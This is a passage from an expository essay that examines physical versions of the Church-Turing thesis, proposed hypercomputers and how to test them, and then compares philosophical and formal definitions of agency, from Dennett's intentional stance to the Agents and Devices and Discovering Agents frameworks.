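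But the detector doesn't help anyone compute anything. To find out whether the 500th Turing machine halts, we would need some reason to believe that the 500th digit gives the answer. Turing remarked in 1950 that a machine with a random element can do more than a Turing machine, but that doesn't mean it can compute more. A random source would help if it were biased towards correct answers. Toby Ord, in *Hypercomputation*, notes that a device with a 51 per cent chance of giving each value of the halting function correctly would be a usable hypercomputer. Presumably one would run it many times for the same value and take the majority answer, which works if its errors are independent.

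Rolling a ball also counts against some bold theses. In most physical theories, the ball's position can be any real number in a range, and almost all real numbers are uncomputable. So rolling it changes its position from one uncomputable number to another, though again nobody learns the value of a function from this.

Piccinini's modest thesis covers only processes that someone could use to find the values of a function. The user must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error, specify in advance the rule that links them, choose the input, and repeat the process. The device must be possible to build and must not break down before it finishes. The rule need not be one that a Turing machine can follow, since that requirement would make the thesis true by definition. A usable device for the halting function would therefore refute the thesis. The detector isn't a counterexample, because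 the user can't choose its input or repeat its output, and no rule stated in advance links the two.

Ord draws a finer distinction using an imaginary mineral. Suppose we could measure lengths with unlimited precision and a rod of this mineral had an uncomputable length. If we knew nothing else about that length, measuring it would be useless. If we had established that all rods of the mineral are equally long, measuring one would help us predict the behaviour of others. We still couldn't use it to compute a function we had defined beforehand. To do that, we would also need a mathematical definition of the length, for example that its nth digit shows whether the nth machine halts. The modest thesis excludes only this last use of the rod, computing an uncomputable function that we had defined beforehand.

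### Gandy's machines

Gandy gave the best-known argument for a physical thesis. It concerns discrete, deterministic machines, which go through separate states, each of which settles the next. Turing's clerk changes one symbol at a time, but Gandy's machines can change any number of parts at once. They satisfy four principles:

1. Form of description. One can describe each state as a finite arrangement of parts, and a fixed rule gives the next state.
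2. Limited hierarchy. Parts may be made of smaller parts, and those of still smaller ones, but only down to a fixed number of levels.
3. Unique assembly. There is a bound on the number of kinds of basic part, and such parts fit together in only one way to make a given state.
4. Local causation. What happens in any region of the machine depends only on its immediate surroundings, which have a bounded size.

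Suppose that every second, each lamp in a row of a million goes on or off depending on its own state and those of its two neighbours (a missing neighbour counts as off). There are 2³ = 8 combinations, so an eight-line table gives the complete rule. A Turing machine can move along a copy of the row, look up each lamp in the table and write down its next state. It needs more than a million steps to match what the lamps do in one second, but it gets the same result. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can in this way compute anything that a machine satisfying the four principles computes.

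The proof depends heavily on local causation. If the first lamp could respond at once to the whole row, however long, its rule could be to light up exactly when the number of lit lamps is the code of a Turing machine that halts. The lamp would then give a value of the halting function in one step. According to *Practical intractability* (2012), Gandy showed that significantly weakening any of the last three principles, in almost any way, makes every function on the whole numbers calculable. The argument therefore depends on having good reasons to believe that the principles hold exactly.

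Gandy argued from two physical assumptions, that a machine's parts have a minimum size and that no signal travels faster than light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so nothing further away can influence a given point in that time. If each part takes up at least one cubic millimetre, a sphere with that radius holds at most about 113 million parts. If there are also only finitely many kinds of part, a finite table covers every possible arrangement.

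As with Turing's analysis, the theorem is separate from the claim that it applies. Gandy's Thesis P is the claim that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies the principles. Ladha and colleagues find it difficult to imagine a buildable device that would violate them. Gurevich objects that Gandy hasn't shown that the principles cover all discrete machines. For example, Gandy's framework doesn't include algorithms whose parts run without a common clock.

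Gandy excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously, from his argument. He also excluded machines in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods can have any length and messengers any speed. He thought that a general thesis about machines was false in such a world. The truth of a physical thesis can thus depend on the physics one assumes. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by stating a separate thesis for each physical theory.

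A world could also have uncomputable laws. Suppose a law of nature made all lamps flicker in the nth second if and only if the nth Turing machine halts. Each lamp would still respond only to its surroundings, but anyone who counted the seconds could learn which machines halt. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, exclude such a law by assuming that the laws are the same at all places and times. They also assume bounds on the speed and density of information, and from these assumptions prove a quantum version of Gandy's theorem.

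The bound on density is harder to state for quantum systems than for lamps. Physicists describe the state of even a small quantum system with numbers that vary continuously, and the digits of one such number could encode the whole halting function. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) concludes that the bound must limit both the number of dimensions and which numbers may occur in the description. Determining which numbers to allow is a problem for physicists.

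### Proposed exceptions

Most designs for a hypercomputer need something infinite. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) lists infinite memory, infinitely many steps, infinitely small parts and infinitely precise measurements, among other things.

In the simplest design, a machine's first step takes half a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, it completes infinitely many steps in one second. To find h(p, x), it writes 0 on a special square and then simulates machine p on input x. It changes the 0 to a 1 if and only if p halts, so after one second the square contains the right answer. Turing's definition doesn't specify how long a step takes. Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl each described accelerating processes of this kind in the early twentieth century.

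A machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before would run into physical limits. Its 60th step would have to take less than a billionth of a billionth of a second, and light travels about the width of an atom in that time. All the moving parts and signals for that step would have to fit into that distance, and the next step would have half as much room. In 2001 the mathematician Brian Davies described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which then does the same. This seems possible in Newtonian mechanics, but Davies pointed out that the atomic and quantum nature of matter prevents it in our universe.

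General relativity allows an endless computation to fit into a finite wait without speeding up the computer. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a solution of Einstein's equations, a computer and its owner can leave the same place on different paths. The computer travels forever by its own clock, while the owner travels for perhaps a year and reaches a point whose past contains the computer's whole journey. The computer simulates machine p and sends a signal if p halts. If no signal has arrived by the end of the year, the owner concludes that p runs forever.

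Nobody knows whether our spacetime has this structure. The region around a huge, rotating black hole might, and there is evidence that such black holes exist, but even the nearest is probably too far away to reach. The philosopher Tim Button raised a deeper problem in 2009. A computer that runs forever on an unbounded supply of matter will break down at some point with probability one. This is especially damaging because the owner takes the absence of a signal to mean that p runs forever, when the computer may have failed before p halted.

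Hajnal Andréka, István Németi and Péter Németi are more hopeful. They argue that their relativistic design doesn't conflict with any accepted scientific principle, and that people might build it one day. If the design could work, it would be a counterexample to Thesis P, since it is discrete and follows deterministic laws but doesn't meet Gandy's principles.

A different kind of exception comes from the equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound in air. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a wave can develop in a way that no Turing machine can compute, even from starting conditions that a Turing machine can compute. Roughly, this is because the wave's later height depends on how steep it was at the start, and a machine may be able to compute a curve's height everywhere without being able to compute its slope. It is not known whether such starting conditions are physically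 possible. Even if they are, the result seems to be a problem only for bold theses, because the uncomputable output is a real number, and getting more of its digits would require measuring the wave more precisely.

Some questions about matter are uncomputable too. A material has a "spectral gap" if its lowest energy level is separated from the next one. Toby Cubitt and colleagues encoded the halting problem in the question of whether certain model materials have a gap. No Turing machine can therefore answer that question for every such material, even from a complete description of how neighbouring particles interact. Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial. A Turing machine may also still be able to simulate the materials, just as a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine without being able to predict whether it will halt.

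Other designs fail because the builder would already need the answers. Hava Siegelmann described neural networks that compute any function on binary strings if their connection strengths can be arbitrary real numbers. To obtain the halting function, the builder has to set some strength to an exact, uncomputable value. Tien Kieu proposed a quantum system whose lowest-energy state would reveal whether a given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. It needs infinite precision, and the user has to know when the system has reached that state, which no Turing machine can determine. The modest thesis so far has no working counterexample, although for the relativistic design this depends more on engineering and astronomy than on logic.

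### Whether anyone could confirm a hypercomputer

Commenters in an online debate about rationality disagreed over whether anyone could ever find out that a box computes the halting function. The debate began between Richard Ngo (ricraz) and Vanessa Kosoy. Ngo doubts what he calls realism about rationality, the view that there is a simple theory of rational thought. Kosoy defended the view and argued that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics. When others objected that strange physics might allow hypercomputation, the person defending this claim, evidently Kosoy again, argued that for any uncomputable function, no series of computable tests can bring our confidence that a box computes it to certainty if it does and to zero if it doesn't.

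We can prove this for a box that answers only yes or no. Suppose such a series of tests existed and the box really did compute the halting function. At some point our confidence would rise above one half and stay there. If the list of answers continued from that point with a wrong answer anywhere in it, our confidence would eventually fall back to one half or lower. To find a later answer, a Turing machine could try out the continuations in which that answer is yes and those in which it is no, and discard each one once confidence falls to one half or lower. Because each question has only two possible answers, the machine would discard every continuation with the wrong answer to that question after finitely many steps. It would then have the right answer, so it could compute the halting function, which is impossible.

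This obstacle does not arise for a function that a Turing machine computes, because we can work out the values ourselves and compare them with the physical system's outputs. Each match makes us more confident that the system computes the function, and the first mismatch reduces that confidence to zero.

Another commenter replied with an imaginary device that runs any program at an accelerating rate and resets itself if the program hasn't halted after one second. Testers could try it on only finitely many programs, but the commenter argued that we accept ordinary computers on the same basis, since nobody can test a program for comparing whole numbers on every pair of numbers. If the cleverest scientists never caught the device in a mistake, it would be reasonable to believe it worked. Kosoy answered that the two cases differ in principle, because our confidence can approach certainty exactly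 when it should for an ordinary computer but not for a hypercomputer.

The commenter also pointed out that the device could report how many steps a program takes to halt. This matters because the proof above relied on there being only two possible answers. If every report is either "never" or a finite number of steps, a patient tester can eventually find any mistake. The tester can check a number by running the program for that many steps, and will discover that a "never" is wrong when the program halts. Confidence in the device can then rise as long as no mistake appears and fall to zero if one does, even though the function is uncomputable.

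Kosoy also objected that a deceptive device might report a "number" whose digits never end. It would seem larger than any number we compared it with, and a reader could never distinguish it from a very long finite number. To exclude this, we have to assume that the device produces only finite outputs. That is a modest assumption about a physical object, and it seems no worse than those we make about ordinary computers. The tests might still take longer than anyone could wait, so in practice much of our confidence would have to come from a well-tested physical theory of how the device works.

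Theory also matters for testing the physical thesis, because no finite record of a device's behaviour can refute it outright. Any such record matches some Turing machine, as in the case of Google Translate. *The principle of a finite density of information* traces this to the thesis's logical form. "No signal travels faster than light" is a claim about all signals, and one faster signal would refute it. The physical thesis is that for every system there is a computable function that matches it in every case. To refute it, one would have to show that some system fails to match each of the infinitely many computable functions. The principles from which one can derive the thesis have the same simple form as the claim about light, so they are easier to test. If one of them failed, the thesis would lose that support but could still be true.

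### Efficient computation

A further claim, often called the extended Church–Turing thesis, concerns speed. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's version from 2003, if any device computes a function in time T(n) on inputs of length n, then a Turing machine computes it in time T(n)ᵏ for some fixed k. For example, if a device computes a function in n² steps, a Turing machine might need n⁶ steps, but never 2ⁿ. Umesh Vazirani and Dorit Aharonov state a version in which the Turing machine may toss coins. Both versions are empirical hypotheses, and one could reject them without rejecting any thesis about which functions are computable.

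Quantum computers may be a counterexample to the thesis about efficient computation, but not to the one about computability. A classical computer may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, to describe 300 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so it can carry out the calculation to any desired accuracy. Standard quantum computers therefore compute no new functions, though they may compute some functions much faster than classical computers do. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that factors large numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows a classical method that does.

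Arrighi and Dowek write that quantum computation "shatters complexity theory" but is harmless to computability theory. The claim about complexity theory is stronger than what anyone has proved. Refuting the extended thesis requires a physical fact, that large quantum computers can work reliably, and a mathematical one, that no classical method comes close to them. Nobody has proved the mathematical one. A proof that some yes-or-no problem can be solved in polynomial time on a quantum computer but not on a classical one would also settle the famous open problem of whether polynomial time is weaker than polynomial memory. In April 2026, *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* still described the extended thesis as "widely conjectured" to be false.

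Experiments alone can't close this gap. When a quantum processor beats a supercomputer, the comparison is with the best known classical method, and someone may later find a better one. The experiment also covers only the input sizes tested, while the thesis is about how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit. If large, error-corrected machines kept factoring longer and longer numbers, that would be strong evidence on the physical side. The case against the extended thesis would then rest on the fact that many mathematicians have looked for a fast classical method and failed to find one. This is similar to supporting the original thesis by the lack of counterexamples, but the evidence is weaker because there is no counterpart here to Turing's analysis of the clerk.

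## Agency as the best description of a system

If an agent is a system that maximises some utility function, everything is an agent, including a rock. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. A rock always gets the highest possible score from a function that assigns 1 to whatever the rock in fact does and 0 to everything else. The same can be done for any other system.

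*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples. A thermostat stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of setting the room to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so whatever a system does is optimal.

The trick resembles Putnam's labelling of a rock's temperatures, and it shows that a definition of agency needs a further restriction. One proposal is that a system is an agent only if describing it in terms of goals is better than describing it in other ways.

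### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we use how it is supposed to work, as when we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

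If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict from the intentional stance that they will duck. Predicting this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye, and then the signals through the nerves to the muscles, would be hopeless. The intentional stance rarely gives exact predictions, but it is still far better than guessing. In chess, Dennett estimates, it usually rules out about nine tenths of the legal moves.

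Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are really in the system, not just in the mind of the person predicting it. His simplest example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars, but some of the dots have the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the list takes about 90 bits.

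By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, if a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of the 225 exceptions takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send every dot. A cleverer code needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions, so the bars are still a real pattern even if nobody thinks of that code. If chance has flipped half the dots, no code will help on average, so there is no longer a pattern.

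Dennett says the picture's name has to belong to a general system that could describe any picture, which rules out calling it "F" and sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so their names would need up to 900 bits each.

The same reply applies to the rock's utility function. A function that gives 1 to "whatever the rock does" has to specify what the rock does, so it is no shorter than a record of the rock's behaviour. The reward function that is zero everywhere is very short, but it doesn't shorten the description of the rock's behaviour either, because it makes all actions equally likely and we would still have to record which one occurred.

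### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It has a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two on stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. These rules are enough to build a universal Turing machine, which could run a chess program. The whole construction might need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

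An observer could predict the next chess move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who recognised a chess player could instead look for a good move, and would often be right. The physical stance gives perfect predictions in this world, because the rule has no exceptions and the grid has no hidden parts. Yet even someone who knew the physics completely would miss a much shorter description if they ignored the chess, so we don't invoke the chess player only because we don't know the physics.

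The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also shows up in the structures of the brain. Dennett disagrees, arguing that natural selection can produce behaviour that follows rules of good reasoning without the brain storing those rules, just as a bird's wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without those principles being written anywhere in the bird.

Dennett's criterion allows two different patterns in the same data to be real. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both get rich, and neither has to be wrong. A system might therefore have both a real pattern of goals and a real pattern of mechanical reactions, and the criterion doesn't determine which to prefer.

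Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism. He proposes judging whether a pattern is real by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having it. If the pattern is real, a short program can do the interpreting. This would also exclude Putnam's rock, because interpreting the rock requires a table that matches each temperature to a label, and that table grows with the length of the run.

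### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It starts with three of Dennett's examples. Physics gives the simpler description of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Its policy network can play well by reacting to the board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short.

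In their formal version, a system receives an input xₜ and produces an output yₜ at each step t. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the history so far. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so each device d gets a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the observed outputs y, given the inputs x, is then a weighted average over all the devices:

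M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

An agent's description contains a utility function u instead of a rule for its outputs. The observer uses a model of the environment to work out which action would bring the most utility in the long run, with later utility counting for less. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Averaging over utility functions, and over all values of ε from 0 to 1, gives a second probability, M_g(y | x). If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

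P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The calculation uses only the system's behaviour, but it assumes that someone has already decided what the system is and what its inputs and outputs are.

In an invented example, a toy robot on a large grid moves one square north, south, east or west at each step. It might be heading for any of 25 marked squares. One is ten squares to the east, and the other 24 are to the west. We see the robot take ten steps east.

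Suppose first that the only alternative to an agent is a device that moves at random. Such a device produces the path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, slightly less than one in a million. An agent that has one of the 25 goals and takes the best step nine times out of ten produces it with probability 0.9¹⁰/25, or about 0.014. The 24 goals in the west add almost nothing to this probability. The odds are about 14,600 to 1 that the robot is an agent.

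But random motion is a weak competitor. Let us add a device, "keep going straight", that picks its first direction at random and then repeats it with probability 0.9. It produces the path with probability 1/4 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.097. The result now depends on how much weight this device gets:

| Devices considered | Probability of the path under devices | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random motion only | 0.00000095 | 14,600 to 1 for an agent |
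| Random motion and "keep going straight", with equal weight | 0.048 | 3.5 to 1 for a device |
| "Keep going straight" and 24 equally weighted rules that fit badly | 0.0039 | 3.6 to 1 for an agent |

Watching the robot go further in a straight line towards a more distant goal would not help us choose between the two descriptions, because each extra step multiplies both probabilities by 0.9. We need a path to which they assign different probabilities. Suppose walls leave only one shortest route to the goal, and it has two turns. The agent makes each turn with probability 0.9. If "keep going straight" divides its remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions, its probability for each turn is 0.1/3. Each turn therefore multiplies the odds for an agent by 27, and two turns multiply them by 729. Someone could then propose a device that turns when it meets a wall, and we would have to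 compare the agent with that device.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices react to two things, the kind of cell in front and the last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules without a random element. Converted into odds, some of their results are:

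| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct path to the magenta one. It is longer, and the blue balloon is hard to reach, so a rule that reacts only to the next cell does badly. Devices in this experiment can easily go straight because they can take their last move into account. The random path fits both descriptions badly, and it counts as a device's only because the method has no "neither" category.

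Another path heads first for the magenta balloon, then turns towards the green one before getting there. The odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but hundreds of trillions to 1 in favour of an agent if they may occasionally change goals. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the observer's idea of what an agent can do.

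### Observables and frames

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, include the observer's choices in their definition of an agent. At a stated level of abstraction, they use three conditions as guidelines for whether a system is an agent: interactivity (it responds to stimuli), autonomy (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptability (it can change its own rules).

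A heating controller switches on at six every morning and shifts that time as it learns when people get up. If we observe only the room temperature, the residents' movements and the heater, the controller is autonomous, because the heater comes on without any stimulus we can see. If we add the controller's clock signal to the inputs, switching on becomes a response to a stimulus, even though the controller itself hasn't changed.

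These guidelines don't mention goals, so the trivial utility function can't satisfy them, but they may still count too many systems as agents. A river responds to rain, shifts its sediment in dry weather, and cuts new channels that change how it responds to the next rain, so it seems to qualify under suitable observables. Floridi and Sanders accept a wide class of agents, including animals and organisations, because they want to discuss good and evil actions without requiring free will or mental states. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) also applies the method to the Turing test and to emergence, and briefly addresses the worry that it leads to relativism.

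Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a reference frame. They begin with four conditions, taken largely from work on living systems by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each needs a separate choice by the observer:

1. An agent is distinct from its surroundings, so we must choose a boundary. When someone uses a stick to feel the way, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment.
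2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball is merely knocked over. To make this distinction in general, we must choose something like a set of causal variables.
3. An agent has goals. Since every system fits some goal, we must choose a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.
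4. An agent adapts what it does to what it observes, so we must choose which changes count as adapting. A fixed rule from situations to actions is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't if we require the system to act differently when the same situation comes up again.

The frame consists of these four choices. Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to them. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame.

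The examples show that people can reasonably choose differently, but calling the choice "arbitrary" seems too strong. A notation for numbers is also a choice, and logicians have good reasons to reject a notation in which a machine can't add 1 to a number. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. In physics, anyone who knows how two frames are related can work out the speed in one from the speed in the other. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Nobody has given a general rule for converting results between frames of agency.

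### Agency as a relation between people and systems

Some sociologists and anthropologists make agency depend on how people treat one another. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is something people ascribe in social situations, not a property of an AI model. They consider ascribing agency inseparable from holding someone to account. They mention a study in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. They conclude that it makes no sense to say one model has more agency than another, as one might say it has more memory.

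They compare definitions of agency on two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, shaping it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. All six definitions they take from 1990s AI research include the first two kinds of flexibility. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any kind of accountability, namely duty.

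Timaite and Castelle also worry that if people regard a program as an agent, its makers may find it easier to blame the program for the harm it does. To test how seriously users take the word "agent", they ask whether users would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

They call the older definitions incoherent if accountability is fundamental to agency, but AI researchers need not share that premise. We predict a fox's movements very well by supposing that it wants to get at the hens, and we don't expect it to answer for what it did. "Agent" probably covers two concepts, someone who is answerable and something that pursues goals, much as Carnap thought "probability" covered two. The argument works well for the first, because a court or a community can make someone answerable by treating them as answerable. It doesn't extend to the second, because a fox would keep hunting whatever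 attitude people took to it.

### Whether convenience can make something an agent

A critic may still object that the convenience of treating something as an agent is a fact about the observer. If I find it convenient to treat my car as stubborn, that doesn't give the car desires. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) make two objections of this kind. The first is that predicting behaviour from the intentional stance doesn't reveal the mechanism that causes it. The second is that whether a system counts as an agent may vary with the level of agency the observer has in mind: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new ones or being the true origin of one's acts. The path that turned from one balloon to another is an example of such variation.

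The better versions of this view don't depend on whether it is convenient to describe a system as an agent. Dennett's criterion is whether a shorter description exists, and one can exist without anyone finding or wanting it. Calling a car stubborn doesn't help predict when it will start, so the description fails the criterion even if it feels natural.

The length of a description depends on the language, but that doesn't make it subjective. Once we choose a programming language, the shortest program that prints a given record has a definite length, called the record's Kolmogorov complexity, although no Turing machine can find it for every record. The philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion for real patterns from a version of Kolmogorov complexity. Similarly, once we settle the weights of the devices and the goals, Bayes' rule gives everyone the same odds.

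For Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. If A and B are general-purpose languages, one can write an interpreter for B in A, a program that runs any program written in B. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, putting it in front of the shortest B program gives an A program that does the same thing. The shortest A program is therefore at most about 1,000 bits longer than the shortest B program, which is a negligible difference for a record of a billion bits.

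The theorem is less reassuring when we compare agents with devices. Orseau and colleagues consider giving each device a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length of its program in bits. They point out that such devices can include an interpreter for agents. If a planning program, which takes a goal and works out the best actions, is 1,000 bits long, then we can redescribe any agent as a device whose program is about 1,000 bits longer than the description of its goal. So however long we watch, the odds that the system is an agent rather than a device can't rise much above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

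Those odds are still enormous, but they reflect how many bits it takes to write a planner in the chosen language. In a language with a built-in command for planning, the device needs only a few extra bits, and nearly all of the agent's advantage disappears. More evidence can't eliminate the difference between the two languages' results, because the bound holds for records of any length.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. A device that plans is then penalized for the time it spends planning, so the bound is much weaker. But agent descriptions are not penalized for planning time, so almost everything may now look like an agent, since one can redescribe any device as a system with a suitable goal. To stop the method from classing everything as an agent, they propose counting the length of a goal twice. This adjustment is sensible, but they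 give no independent reason for counting it twice rather than one and a half times.

So the reply rebuts the charge that agency is whatever an observer finds convenient, but the choice of language still needs a justification, because changing the language can change whether a system counts as an agent. Computability has less of this problem. Moving from Turing machines to the lambda calculus changes the length of programs but not which functions are computable.

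Settling the language would not answer the separate complaint about mechanisms. AlphaGo's policy network reacts to the board without looking ahead. A program that searched through future positions but always made the same moves as the network would get exactly the same odds, because the calculation depends only on behaviour. On Dennett's view, this is the right result. Someone who thinks an agent has to choose its actions because of their consequences will want to examine the system's mechanism.

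## Agency as a feature of how a system works

To examine how a system works, we first have to decide which part of the world counts as the system. The formal picture, in which an agent and its environment take turns, starts with the boundary between them already drawn. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of rational agents, uses two characters to explain why drawing it is hard.

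Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs, and she is smaller than the world she has to model. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

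Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei in being separate from its environment. It considers every environment that a Turing machine could compute and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No Turing machine can compute AIXI, so none of these environments contains it. Every physical agent, like Emmy, is part of its environment.

For Emmy, even the idea of choosing is unclear. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each action would bring. If it proves that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." If the program proved P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if"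 statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can prove all this from its code, so it can prove that P is true if P is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore proves P and takes the $5.

### The case of *E. coli*

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, uses the bacterium *E. coli*, a much simpler case than Emmy. Biologists say that it looks for food, but their models of its chemistry contain no goals. Receptors on its surface bind nutrients such as the amino acid aspartate. When they bind more, a protein inside the cell passes fewer phosphate groups to a second protein, which makes the bacterium's motors reverse when it carries phosphate. The bacterium therefore tumbles less often and keeps swimming in the same direction. A slower reaction resets the receptors'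 sensitivity, so the cell in effect compares the present concentration with that of the recent past.

Nothing in these equations marks some molecules as the agent or some outcome as its aim. The cell membrane seems an obvious boundary partly because we already think of the bacterium as one thing. If agency is a feature of mechanisms, there should be some fact about the chemistry that makes "it looks for food" true of the bacterium and false of a grain of dust that happens to drift towards the same nutrients.

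### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

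Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves as intended only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter can now change p and q:

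| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse passes the test if it switches sides according to the table. The experimenter keeps each setting for many rounds so that the mouse can find out about the change. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has settled into a habit, would not show whether it adapts.

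To make the test exact, Kenton and colleagues use three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. They give each a "mechanism variable" that describes how it depends on the others: the mouse's decision rule for the choice, p for position and q for reward. The experimenter varies one mechanism and checks whether a second one changes, while holding the rest fixed. In this example, the decision rule changes in response to both p and q.

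The mouse might want the cheese, or it might just like being on the right. To find out, the experimenter hands out cheese without regard to where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. In general, variable V is a decision and variable W is what it aims at if two things hold:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else.
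2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's when V no longer affects anything.

The mouse's choice and its reward meet both conditions. The reward has no further effects anyway, and if the choice didn't affect where the mouse went, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions and aims, given five assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after every intervention. Another is that only decisions can meet the two conditions, which comes close to assuming that only an agent could pass. The theorem shows that the procedure finds ideal agents in a model that contains them. It gives little support to the separate claim that everything that passes in the physical world is an agent in the informal sense.

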